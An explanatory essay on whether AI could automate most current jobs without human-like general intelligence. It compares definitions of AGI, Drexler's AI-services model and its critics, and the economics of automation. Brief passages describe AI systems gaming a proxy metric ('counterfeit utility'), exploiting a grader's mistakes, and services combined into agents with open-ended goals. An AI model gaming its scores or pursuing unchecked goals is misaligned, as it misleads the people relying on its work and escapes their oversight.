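# Can AI automate most current jobs without human-like general intelligence?

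## What the two kinds of definition say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, rather than only at a single task such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several companies say they aim to build it, but there is no agreed definition. Some people define AGI by what a system accomplishes, especially the share of paid work it can take over. Others define it by what the system is, either a mind that understands or a general ability to learn anything a person can learn. The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition but not another. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close with its new model, Astra, Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field had reached AGI years earlier by some older definitions, and that by others AI systems still lack essential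 abilities.

Suppose a firm buys software that does an accountant's whole job for less than the accountant cost. It keeps the books, prepares the tax returns, writes to clients and queries the occasional invoice. But it can't learn new skills after its training. After a month of patient correction with a shipping office's manuals, it would be no better at chartering a vessel than it was on the first day. Would this software count as AGI?

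If AGI means a system that can replace an office worker, arguably yes. If it means a system that can do most of the economy's work, no, because accountancy is a small part of that work. Now suppose that developers build a thousand such programs, one for each of a thousand occupations, and put them behind a single screen, so that customers never know which program is answering them. Not one of the thousand can learn a new trade. The bundle may well do most of the economy's work all the same. Someone who thinks that AGI has to be able to learn new skills will still refuse it the name, and someone who thinks that AGI has to understand what it is doing has no more to go on than before. (Whether software that cannot learn could really do an accountant's whole job, next year's tax law included, is itself in dispute. The case simply grants it.)

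### Definitions that count work

The earliest known use of the term is close to a job description. Mark Gubrud, a physicist worried about arms races between states with automated factories and armies, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference in 1997. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant AI that at least matches the human brain "in complexity and speed", can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used at almost any stage of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, interpret the comparison with the brain as a requirement about how the machine works inside. But Gubrud wrote in his next sentence that such systems need not copy the brain, be "conscious" or have any competence that their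 application does not call for. He cared that they could take a person's place in running a mine or planning a battle.

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, made jobs the explicit measure in a 2005 article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs, drawn from America's Job Bank classifications. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner and marriage counselor, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide, so a good part of the test requires a robot.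 Nilsson expected colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs and that doing them is what human-level AI means.

*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Nilsson first asked for programs that do the jobs and later asked only whether "we have the capability to automate them". One reason was that many current jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The change separates feasibility (whether a system could do the work) from adoption (whether employers use it).

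MIRI suggested running the test as a long series of vocational exams, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's license. It conceded that this would be a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all. The employment test therefore requires more breadth than any one person has, but it would not rule out the thousand programs that cannot learn, as long as some of them could operate machines for physical work. According to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, an unofficial timeline of such wordings, Nilsson wanted researchers to build "general-purpose, educable systems" and not a special-purpose system for each job, but he offered this as advice about method and did not make it a requirement of the test.

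It matters whether a definition counts tasks, jobs or occupations. A task is one piece of work, such as reconciling a bank statement. A job is the bundle of tasks for which an employer pays one worker, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as accountants. If every job consisted of ten equal tasks and software could do nine of the ten tasks in each, it could do 90 percent of all tasks but no whole job. Nilsson counted jobs, while "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers, requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

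OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI only in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Later writers often quote this definition. "Outperform" sets a high bar, which Morris and colleagues thought corresponds roughly to the top one percent of skilled adults on their own scale. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work is measured by wages, hours or number of workers. It also doesn't mention physical work, though Morris and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's closing of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not have physical work in mind.

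METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organization that evaluates AI models, reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even when a project lasts several months. The briefing also lists thresholds that measure AI's consequences rather than its abilities, such as $100 billion in profits or 10 percent growth in world output. A company could in principle earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot without replacing any accountants.

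All of these definitions are functional, meaning that they classify a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how it works inside. For the question about jobs, the relevant definition of functional AGI is somewhat less demanding than the charter's. It is AI that can do most of today's jobs at least as well and as cheaply as people do.

### Definitions that count abilities

AI researchers overlooked Gubrud's paper, and the term was introduced again in the early 2000s. Ben Goertzel was looking for a book title, disliked "strong AI", and took "AGI" from Shane Legg. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* gives their loose description, which does not mention jobs. An AGI would have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", would solve varied problems in varied contexts and, unlike the accountant's software, would learn to solve problems it did not know about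 when its makers built it.

Legg later joined Morris and other researchers in trying to turn the idea into a scale, which sorts systems by performance and generality. Performance is measured against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system is at or above the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard, so a Competent AGI must reach at least the median on most cognitive tasks. The accountant's software might be Expert, but it would count as narrow, like chess programs and grammar checkers.

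Their first rule is to judge capabilities, not processes, so an AGI need not be conscious or think and understand as people do. They also ask for potential, not deployment, so a system that law or custom keeps out of the workplace could still qualify. These rules would fit a functional definition that left out economic value. But they also require what they call metacognitive abilities, chiefly learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. This is consistent with their first rule because an examiner can observe learning from outside, by giving the system an unfamiliar task and whatever a person would get, then seeing whether it improves. The requirement does rule out the thousand programs, however much work they do.

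*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by comparison with humans. A system counts as AGI once it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper bases its measure of these skills on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from about a century of test results, using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. The measure covers ten broad abilities, among them general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100 percent means AGI. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep acquiring new information, so a system that retained nothing new could never score above 90 percent. The paper tests abilities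 separately because a system may get through a broad task by compensating for an ability it lacks, in which case the task would not reveal what is missing.

"A Definition of AGI" says that its score concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", leaves out the specialized know-how that employers pay for, and does not directly predict automation. The score also compares an AI with one educated person, not with the combined skills of all educated people. An AI could score 100 percent and, like most graduates, be unable to do an accountant's job on its first day, though one would expect it to learn.

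François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, goes further and treats intelligence as almost entirely a matter of learning. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge and practice. By that standard, a system that can do a thousand jobs because someone trained it on each one has shown skill but very little intelligence. Chollet has called automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

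These definitions are cognitive. They are based on either a set of mental abilities or the ability to learn, both of which can in principle be tested.

### Definitions that ask for a mind

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the claim, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands. If AGI means such a machine, completing jobs or passing tests can't settle whether a machine qualifies. Morris and colleagues left strong AI out of their scale because scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious. This meaning of AGI is still common outside the technical literature. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean either superhuman intelligence or something like "does it have a soul or is it conscious?"

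"Metaphysical" is a convenient description for definitions of this kind, not an established technical term with a known originator. People who hold such views are more likely to speak of "true" AGI, and others use "metaphysical" as a complaint. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, presents the pragmatist's argument that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding something more "looks like metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact".

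The table sets out what each definition would accept as proof, and how the bundle of a thousand programs would fare.

| Definition | Kind | What would count as proof | The thousand programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Functional, with a cognitive clause | Systems that can fill almost any industrial or military role that needs a human brain | Doubtful, since they cannot acquire new general knowledge |
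| Nilsson, 2005 | Functional | Machines able to do ordinary jobs, manual ones included | Pass, if some are robots |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Functional | Autonomous systems that beat people at most economically valuable work | Pass, if they do better than people and not merely as well |
| Chollet, 2019 | Cognitive | Quick learning of skills for which nobody prepared the system | Fail |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Cognitive | At least median skilled performance on most non-physical tasks, and the ability to learn new ones | Fail |
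| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Cognitive | Full marks across ten human mental abilities | Fail, on memory storage at least |
| Searle's "strong AI", 1980 | Metaphysical | Real understanding, for which there is no agreed test | Undecided |

*Evolving definitions of powerful AI* sorts definitions differently, with four labels (processes, generality, performance and impacts), and often gives one definition two or three of them. People wrote these definitions for their own purposes, not to fit a scheme, so a definition can be mixed, as Gubrud's is.

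### Miessler's two AGIs

Miessler (2025), in the blog post *Functional vs. Technical AGI*, distinguishes the two kinds more clearly than most of the academic papers do. He calls an AI system functional AGI if it can "replace a knowledge worker from 2022", and technical AGI if it can "generalize its current knowledge and learning to challenges it's never seen before". He expects functional AGI to come first and thinks it is the one that matters, because someone still loses a good job or fails to get one even if the work is done by 319 separate models behind elaborate coordinating software.

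Miessler's "technical" AGI belongs with Chollet's definition and not with Searle's strong AI. He describes it in terms of coping with unseen challenges, an ability that a tester can check for. He also calls it academic and pure and says that he does not feel qualified to pin it down, but his description does not mention understanding or consciousness, so his post does not address whether an AI has a mind.

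His functional AGI is also less narrow than it looks, because the duties he lists require some generalization. They include taking feedback, changing direction when the scope of a project changes, and adjusting to a workplace "where tomorrow could look different than yesterday". He acknowledges this when he writes that the system generalizes "enough" to replace a human. People who disagree about whether jobs can be automated before AI has human-like general intelligence mainly disagree about how much generalization is enough.

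MIRI ran into the same difficulty in a 2013 post but didn't mention it. It described a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs, and argued that this AI would lack general intelligence because it could not necessarily transfer learning from one domain to another. But MIRI's preferred working definition was Nilsson's employment test, which a good enough kludge would pass. MIRI seems to have assumed that any system able to pass all the test's exams would have trained itself for them. That was a natural assumption in 2013, but Miessler's 319 models put it in doubt.

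### What "human-like general intelligence" can mean

The question of whether AI can automate most current jobs without human-like general intelligence therefore has at least three versions, and they don't have the same answer.

If "human-like general intelligence" means a human profile of abilities, as in the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, then AI can very likely automate most current jobs without it. Few jobs draw on the whole profile. For example, the battery tests simple reaction time and keeping a musical beat, and a tax accountant can do the job while being very bad at both. Some gaps would hurt performance in almost every job, such as being unable to remember clients from one day to the next, but that shows a need for one ability rather than the full set.

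If human-like general intelligence instead means a general ability to learn, the question is open, and evidence can help answer it. The answer depends on how much of ordinary work is new to the person doing it, and on whether developers can train a system in advance to do what an employee learns on the job. The accountant's software lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience on the job without a new training run by the developer. If most jobs need continual learning, the thousand programs are unrealistic, though they may be feasible if a new training run every few months is a good enough substitute.

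"Human-like general intelligence" may also mean having a mind that understands what it is doing. The answer then depends on whether a program could do everything an accountant does without understanding any of it. People who think it could will answer yes, while those who think that doing all of the work well is understanding will answer no, and employment figures would not change either answer.

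### Objections to the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones objects that economic definitions mix a claim about ability with the economics of deployment. Economic value is not a cognitive property. A system may displace workers because it is cheap and available at any scale, even if nothing in it matches human thought, as with a mediocre translation at a hundredth of the price. A system may also equal people at things that have no labor market. He accepts that a definition based on labor substitution can suit a forecast about labor, as long as nobody presents it as a direct measurement of cognition.

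That seems right, and it applies to the milder functional definition too, since "as cheaply" is a condition about prices. If computing became cheaper, a system could become functional AGI with no change in what it can do. Asking about feasibility instead of adoption, as Nilsson came to do, removes only part of the problem because, as Aguilera Briones also notes, it is hard to establish that a system could do a job until somebody has tried it in one.

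He also used his scheme to test the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. That AI could qualify as AGI under definitions based on performance on chosen tasks, but not under those based on human ability profile or efficient learning. The economic definitions left the question open without evidence that AI had replaced labor on a broad scale. The details deserve some caution because he chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and he says independent raters have yet to check it. The table above is consistent with his results, though.

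Cognitive definitions have the opposite weakness. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warned that human tests are designed for people who already have the basic features of human intelligence, and that a new technology often transforms a whole process rather than taking over a person's role in it. Measuring AI against human abilities may therefore be no guide to how useful it will be, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that it is.

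*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the more general objection that every definition of AGI contains choices about what to value, because "intelligence", like "health", is a term of both description and praise. The OpenAI charter counts economically valuable work, so it leaves out work such as raising one's own children and treats it as worth less. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which ranks mental work above manual work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that exclusion especially puzzling, since physical tasks are no harder to test. Judging results and ignoring inner processes is also a choice about what to value. They accept that definitions involve such choices, but think people should make them openly and not present them as technical details. The choices also affect when AI will meet a definition, since it will meet one that excludes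 the work of dishwashers and home health aides sooner than one that includes it.

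## The case that most jobs can be automated first

People who think that AI will automate most current jobs before it has a general ability to learn rely on an argument with five steps. Few of them write out every step, and they stress different ones, but the whole argument runs like this:

1. Most current jobs consist mainly of known tasks, meaning tasks that people have done many times before.
2. Known tasks leave records of how people did them, or else someone can score the results.
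3. Developers can train AI systems on those records and scores.
4. Enough of these systems, properly coordinated, can replace the worker.
5. Nothing so far requires a system that can learn anything a person can learn.

The accountant in the earlier example reconciles bank statements, prepares tax returns and chases unpaid invoices. Accounting firms have huge numbers of completed examples of each task, and many mistakes show up on their own because the columns don't balance or the tax office sends the return back. A developer could train one system on each task and write another program to pass work between them. None of these systems could learn to charter a vessel, but the accountant's work doesn't require that ability.

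The conclusion is about learning, though it is easily mistaken for a claim about consciousness. RethinkX's *Myth* (2026), a page from a think tank that forecasts technological disruptions, argues that a robot doesn't need to contemplate the meaning of life to fold laundry. That is true, but the robot may still need a general ability to learn. On that point RethinkX relies on examples of narrow success, such as chess engines and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins and can do nothing else. These examples show that AI can be superhuman at one task without being general, but they don't show that most jobs consist of such tasks.

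### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler developed the most detailed version of the argument at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) responds to a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself. Drexler started from how developers produce AI. They choose a task, train a system to do it, and offer the result as a service, such as translation or speech recognition. Rohin Shah's (2019) forum summary of the report defines a service as an AI system that performs a particular task within set limits on its output, resources and running time. Drexler expected services to expand until they covered practically everything people do, and called the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

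An AI service can know a great deal and still have a limited job. Drexler's example is translation, a task that ends when the text is translated. Knowing some history, chemistry and psychology helps a translator, and a translation service could know more about these subjects than any person while doing nothing but translating.

He also separated learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new long-term memories, the engineer could still solve hard problems, which would clearly take intelligence. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. Each released version of a system can be fixed software, while the learning happens in a development process that pools the experience of many copies. A fleet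 of self-driving cars can collect data from millions of miles of driving in a day, and the developer can then send every car the same upgrade.

Software that does an accountant's work could keep up with tax law without learning on the job if its developer trained a new version on the new rules and replaced every old copy. People who think most jobs require learning on the fly doubt that such updates could be frequent or specific enough.

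In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) wrote that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". The collection of services includes one that develops new services. If a customer brings a task that no existing service covers, the development service builds one that does, so the collection can take on any task even though no single service can. Drexler regarded the collection as a form of general intelligence and denied only that general intelligence has to take the form of a single agent.

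Drexler's proposal is awkward support for the claim that jobs can be automated without general intelligence, since a finished system of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) would have it. But automating today's jobs requires much less than that. Today's jobs are a fixed list, and human engineers can build whatever services are still needed to cover it, as they do now. Drexler expected inventing new methods and framing new problems to depend on human insight for some time. During that period, the engineers would supply the general ability to learn, and their products would only have to do the jobs on the list. The CAIS service that develops new services becomes essential if jobs start to change faster than engineers can keep up.

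### Where the records and scores come from

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, disagreed with many of his conclusions. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He suggested that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might keep succeeding wherever data is plentiful without ever producing systems that reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as people do. If the same happened in most professions, society would change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way safety researchers usually discuss.

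Ngo used "AGI" to mean one system that does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as or better than any human. That is far above human-like general intelligence, since a machine that could learn new work as well as an ordinary graduate would not come close to it. Ngo therefore conceded less than it may seem, because services could arrive long before his AGI but after a machine with a graduate's ability to learn.

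In the lawyer example, much also depends on what the records contain. Court documents preserve the finished arguments, but they mostly leave out the telephone call in which a lawyer talked a client out of suing, or the decision to omit a weak point from the brief. A system trained on the documents would have to infer such judgments from their results. Whether it could is an empirical question, and Ngo offered the example as a possibility, without claiming evidence for it.

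Developers may be able to train AI to do a job without records of past work if they have a reliable way to tell good work from bad. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a system attempts a task many times, a grader marks each attempt, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a forum post giving one writer's interpretation of recent progress, argues that this method has already given several glimpses of performance at or above the best human level, using a reasonable amount of data to define the tasks, settings and graders. The grader may itself be a language model, as long as the developers stop the system from exploiting its mistakes.

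Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory on this idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Older automation took over routine tasks that people could write explicit rules for. In their view, what can be automated now depends on whether people can measure the work, however much training or prestige it involves: "Any task that can be reduced to a metric can be industrialized". They consider the debate over whether such systems count as AGI a distraction, because machines and people are good at different things and exact parity with humans has no special economic meaning.

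Their theory compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall. The theory uses these two costs to divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
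| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Reconciling a bank statement would fall in the Safe Industrial Zone. A ten-year tax plan for a group of companies might fall in the Runaway Risk Zone, if software could draft it in minutes but a senior accountant would need weeks to check it. Catalini and colleagues think chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because a user can judge them in seconds. They also expect firms to use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone, because a firm that skips the checks keeps the savings and passes part of the risk to everyone else.

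Work that can't be measured now can become measurable. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts have good reason to turn what they know into training data and thereby help build their own replacements. Something similar can happen with physical work. RethinkX expects people to operate robots remotely at first, while the AI learns from the recordings. Remote operation doesn't itself automate the job, but it produces a detailed record of work that wasn't recorded before.

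A measurement can also miss what matters. Suppose a developer trained the accountant's software to maximize the share of returns that the tax office accepts without question. A return that claimed no deductions at all would score very well, but the client would overpay. Catalini and colleagues use the term "counterfeit utility" for output that satisfies a metric but not the purpose behind it. The second step of the argument therefore depends on having a score that still tracks good work after developers have heavily trained a system to raise it.

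Catalini and colleagues' paper supports only part of the case for narrow automation. It presents a theoretical model and does not measure actual jobs. They also expect AI systems to become able to learn continually, run experiments and perhaps cope with entirely new environments. They think the economy will change whether or not anyone calls these systems AGI, but this does not imply that the systems will stay narrow.

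### Putting the pieces together

The next step is to combine separate systems so that together they can do a worker's job, as in Miessler's example of 319 models. He estimates that such a collection could affect about a billion knowledge workers, and adds that a truly general system, if it came first, would do the same jobs "as a bonus". This all depends on the models doing the job "to the level of a decent knowledge worker", and Miessler describes the coordination they would need only as "some insane orchestration".

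Human organizations can do things that no individual can, and Drexler expected AI systems to benefit from the same division of labor. A chemical company needs organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers, and it would gain little by merging their daily work into one mind. Whoever runs the plant has to know something about each field, but only a small part of what the specialists know. Drexler also noted that this division of labor sometimes appears in AI systems without anyone planning it. In one translation system, a managing component learned to send fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks, and during training those networks came to specialize in different features of language.

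To coordinate the services, Drexler proposed a method that neural networks already use. A network can represent an object as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Similar objects end up close together. If developers put tasks and services on the same map, a program can send each task to the nearest service. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, was already matching customers with products this way among billions of items. If a task had no service nearby, a slower and more expensive system would train a new one. If that failed, a still broader research system would look for a new method.

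Long jobs create another difficulty, because small errors accumulate. If one mistake spoils the result, a system that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will succeed at a 1,000-step task only about 37 percent of the time. If three such systems vote on every step and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million steps, and the task will succeed more than 99 percent of the time. In the newsletter *Uncharted Territories*, Pueyo describes a paper reporting that agents built on a cheap, older version of ChatGPT completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into tiny steps and voting on each.

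The result is relevant because the reliability came from how the work was organized, not from a more capable model. But someone must first be able to divide the work into small steps that have right answers. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but copies of the same model tend to go wrong in the same places. Catalini and colleagues warn that when firms use AI to check AI, shared blind spots produce false confidence.

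### What it costs to go task by task

Even if developers could build a separate system for every task, they might find it cheaper to build one general system and adapt it. Suppose a bespoke system costs *c* for each task. A general system costs *G* once, plus *a* for each task to which developers adapt it. For *n* tasks, the bespoke route costs *cn* and the general route costs *G* + *an*. The two totals are equal when

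*n* = *G* / (*c* − *a*)

and the general route is cheaper for any larger number of tasks.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, uses hypothetical costs of $999 billion for a general system, $1 billion to adapt it to each task, and $1 trillion for each bespoke system. The two routes cost the same for one task, and the general system is cheaper from the second task onward. If each bespoke system instead cost $5 billion, a figure invented here for illustration, the general system would break even at about 250 tasks (999 / (5 − 1)).

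| Tasks automated | Bespoke systems at $5 billion each | General system plus adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $250 billion | $1,049 billion |
| 250 | $1,250 billion | $1,249 billion |
| 1,000 | $5,000 billion | $1,999 billion |

These figures are hypothetical, but they show that task-by-task automation works well if a few hundred systems would cover most of the work in most jobs. It can also earn money sooner, which the totals don't show. A bespoke system can start earning after $5 billion of spending, whereas the general system costs $999 billion before it automates anything. Investors who doubt that anyone can build the general system will prefer the bespoke route even if it costs more in the end.

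The crossing point depends heavily on the gap between *c* and *a*. If bespoke systems cost $2 billion each, it moves from about 250 tasks to 999, and if they cost no more than an adaptation, the general route never becomes less expensive. Drexler gave a reason to expect bespoke costs to fall as services accumulate. Developers can reuse a service for similar tasks and use a near match as a starting point for the next service.

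Task-by-task automation also leaves less valuable work unautomated. If automating a task would bring in $3 billion, nobody will spend $5 billion on a bespoke system for it. Once a general system exists, adapting it to that task for $1 billion is a good investment. The general system's original cost no longer matters, because someone has already paid it, for whatever reason. Adapting the system is therefore the cheaper way to automate the next task, even if bespoke systems have automated only 20 tasks by then. For this reason, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that automation will go quickly from almost no tasks to almost all of them. It describes Drexler's report as giving the impression that automation would spread slowly, starting with the cheapest tasks.

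However, according to the post, general models cost more to run, so a company that has adapted one to a task will want to shrink it. A translation system could probably work at a fraction of the size, while a system that did a chief executive's job might need to be as general as possible.

### The pull toward one system

Ngo's objections to Drexler suggest that even a successful collection of services would turn into something more unified. One reason is that much complex work doesn't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations and reading, and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how a service that understood ideas would pass that impression to a service that wrote essays. He accepted that an AI might have separate parts inside, but argued that systems whose parts and connections people had to specify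 would lose to systems that learned their own internal organization.

Shah made a similar point from the history of deep learning, in which training one network from input to output had beaten structured designs in vision and language. He still expected services to come first, since structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought a single general agent would do better at most tasks once somebody could build one. His view supports the argument's prediction that services will come first, but suggests they would not keep their lead for long.

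Ngo added that people use largely the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed the same faculties, building them once would be more efficient, in a system that could also learn new tasks quickly and save the cost of retraining. The reasoning is the same as in the cost example, with shared abilities in place of *G*.

His last reason concerns control. A company would have little reason to keep a chief executive who could no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. Firms would combine AI services into systems that make decisions and act on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous. Ngo also thought that combining services for new tasks would require an overseer with a broad understanding of the world. He guessed Drexler would reply that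 the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree only about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past examples to learn from, and the next technology may be unlike any of them, so a narrow system could easily miss what is new. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but if one existed, it could replace many of the narrow services too. Shah replied that he couldn't really explain how to build the service and was relying on the broader trend of AI systems taking on increasingly complex tasks.

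Since 2019, AI companies have moved toward training a foundation model on a very broad range of data and then adapting it to particular uses through further training or written instructions, an approach that neither Drexler nor his critics described exactly. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) admitted that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas a single kind of model now translates, summarizes, writes code and answers medical questions. He also conceded that language models had weakened "significantly (but not decisively)" his argument that combining so many abilities in one system would be needlessly complicated. But he wrote that "generality facilitates specialization", and he thought his larger picture had held up because people still use the models for focused tasks and adapt them to do those tasks better or more cheaply.

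One commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* was more critical, writing that Drexler had described a world of services that people combine like tools or businesses, but that what emerged was three big laboratories with three big models. The post's author replied that a general model can still do modular work, as general human assistants do in an economy full of specialized jobs.

Both descriptions fit, since the models are broad and their uses are often narrow. The argument about jobs depends on when a foundation model acquires its breadth, which is in training, before anyone puts it to work. A model can know something about every trade without being able to learn a new one afterwards. The shift to foundation models is therefore compatible with the claim that automating jobs doesn't require a system that can learn anything, though it contradicts the expectation that each system would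 have only narrow abilities. Someone who defines general intelligence as broad knowledge that developers can readily adapt, as the post does, will say that today's approach already relies on it.

### The step that carries most weight

The claim most likely to fail is that enough coordinated systems can replace the worker. Developers already train systems on records and scores, and where records are missing, they can often pay people to produce them. Serious critics dispute the claim that jobs consist mainly of known tasks, but even a job made up entirely of familiar tasks may not be divisible among separate systems.

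Suppose a client asks their accountant to delay an invoice. An attentive accountant may notice that this is the third such request since spring, suspect that the client is running out of money, and call. Each task involved is ordinary, but it is hard to recognize that a request about an invoice calls for a conversation about insolvency, and to know which facts from the tax file are relevant. Recognizing this is also a task, so a developer could in principle train a system to do it. But it leaves few records to train on, and the developer may have to wait a year to score the result, until the client's business fails or recovers. If the task takes a broad understanding of the world, as Ngo thought an overseer would need, then the program that coordinates the individual services would need general intelligence even if the services themselves don't.

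Much of the case now depends on whether a foundation model is broad enough to do the coordinating without being able to learn everything a person can. Alternatively, people could do the coordinating. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" arrangement, in which people decide what they want, machines carry it out, and people check the result and answer for it. If one accountant could direct systems that do the work of ten, nine jobs would disappear even though no machine did any of them in full. This would work only if directing and checking took up a small part of the working day. It would also require a supply of experienced accountants, and Catalini and colleagues point out that people gain experience by doing the routine work that the machines would take over.

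## The case that doing most jobs takes general intelligence

The opposing argument starts from the parts of a job that nobody can list in advance. A client's bookkeeper quits and leaves the accountant a spreadsheet that only the bookkeeper understood. The tax office replaces its filing website a week before a deadline. A partner asks for a set of accounts to be "tidied up" and doesn't say what is untidy about them. The accountant once booked a foreign invoice in the wrong currency, and has checked the currency on every invoice since. The argument generalizes from cases like these:

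1. A job is a responsibility for results, and the tasks it involves keep changing.
2. Some of what comes up is new, so nobody can train a system for it beforehand.
3. A system that can't cope with the new parts can't hold the job, however well it does the rest.
4. A system that copes with them across most occupations must be able to learn unfamiliar work.
5. That ability is general intelligence in the sense that matters here, so doing most jobs requires it.

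The argument requires only that most jobs contain some novelty that the worker can't leave to someone else, even though nine-tenths of an accountant's week, for example, may be routine. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire other abilities and deal with unfamiliar problems. On this view, employers pay for the meta-capability even when the job advertisement lists only skills.

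Tests of AI on paid work tend to leave out the unfamiliar parts of a job, for practical reasons. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*. The professional who had done each project supplied the written brief and the files, so the agent had enough information to finish. To make the test repeatable, they dropped projects that required dealing with other people, and kinds of work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A high score on the remaining projects therefore wouldn't show whether an agent could work out what a vague client wanted. Mazeika and colleagues relied on human evaluators because, they report, even judging the finished work often took "on-the-job learning".

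### Patel's editors

Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, reached his version of the argument by trying to automate some of his own work. He spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post, and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, purely language-based tasks. The larger problem was that they didn't improve from one session to the next. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about his audience and his tastes and changing how they worked. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and told a model what he had done, its next suggestions were often good, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

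He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt and goes home at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that white-collar work would probably be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on the various tasks is valuable and fairly easy to collect. Patel replied that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many of the subtasks tolerably but couldn't build up the context that makes an employee useful.

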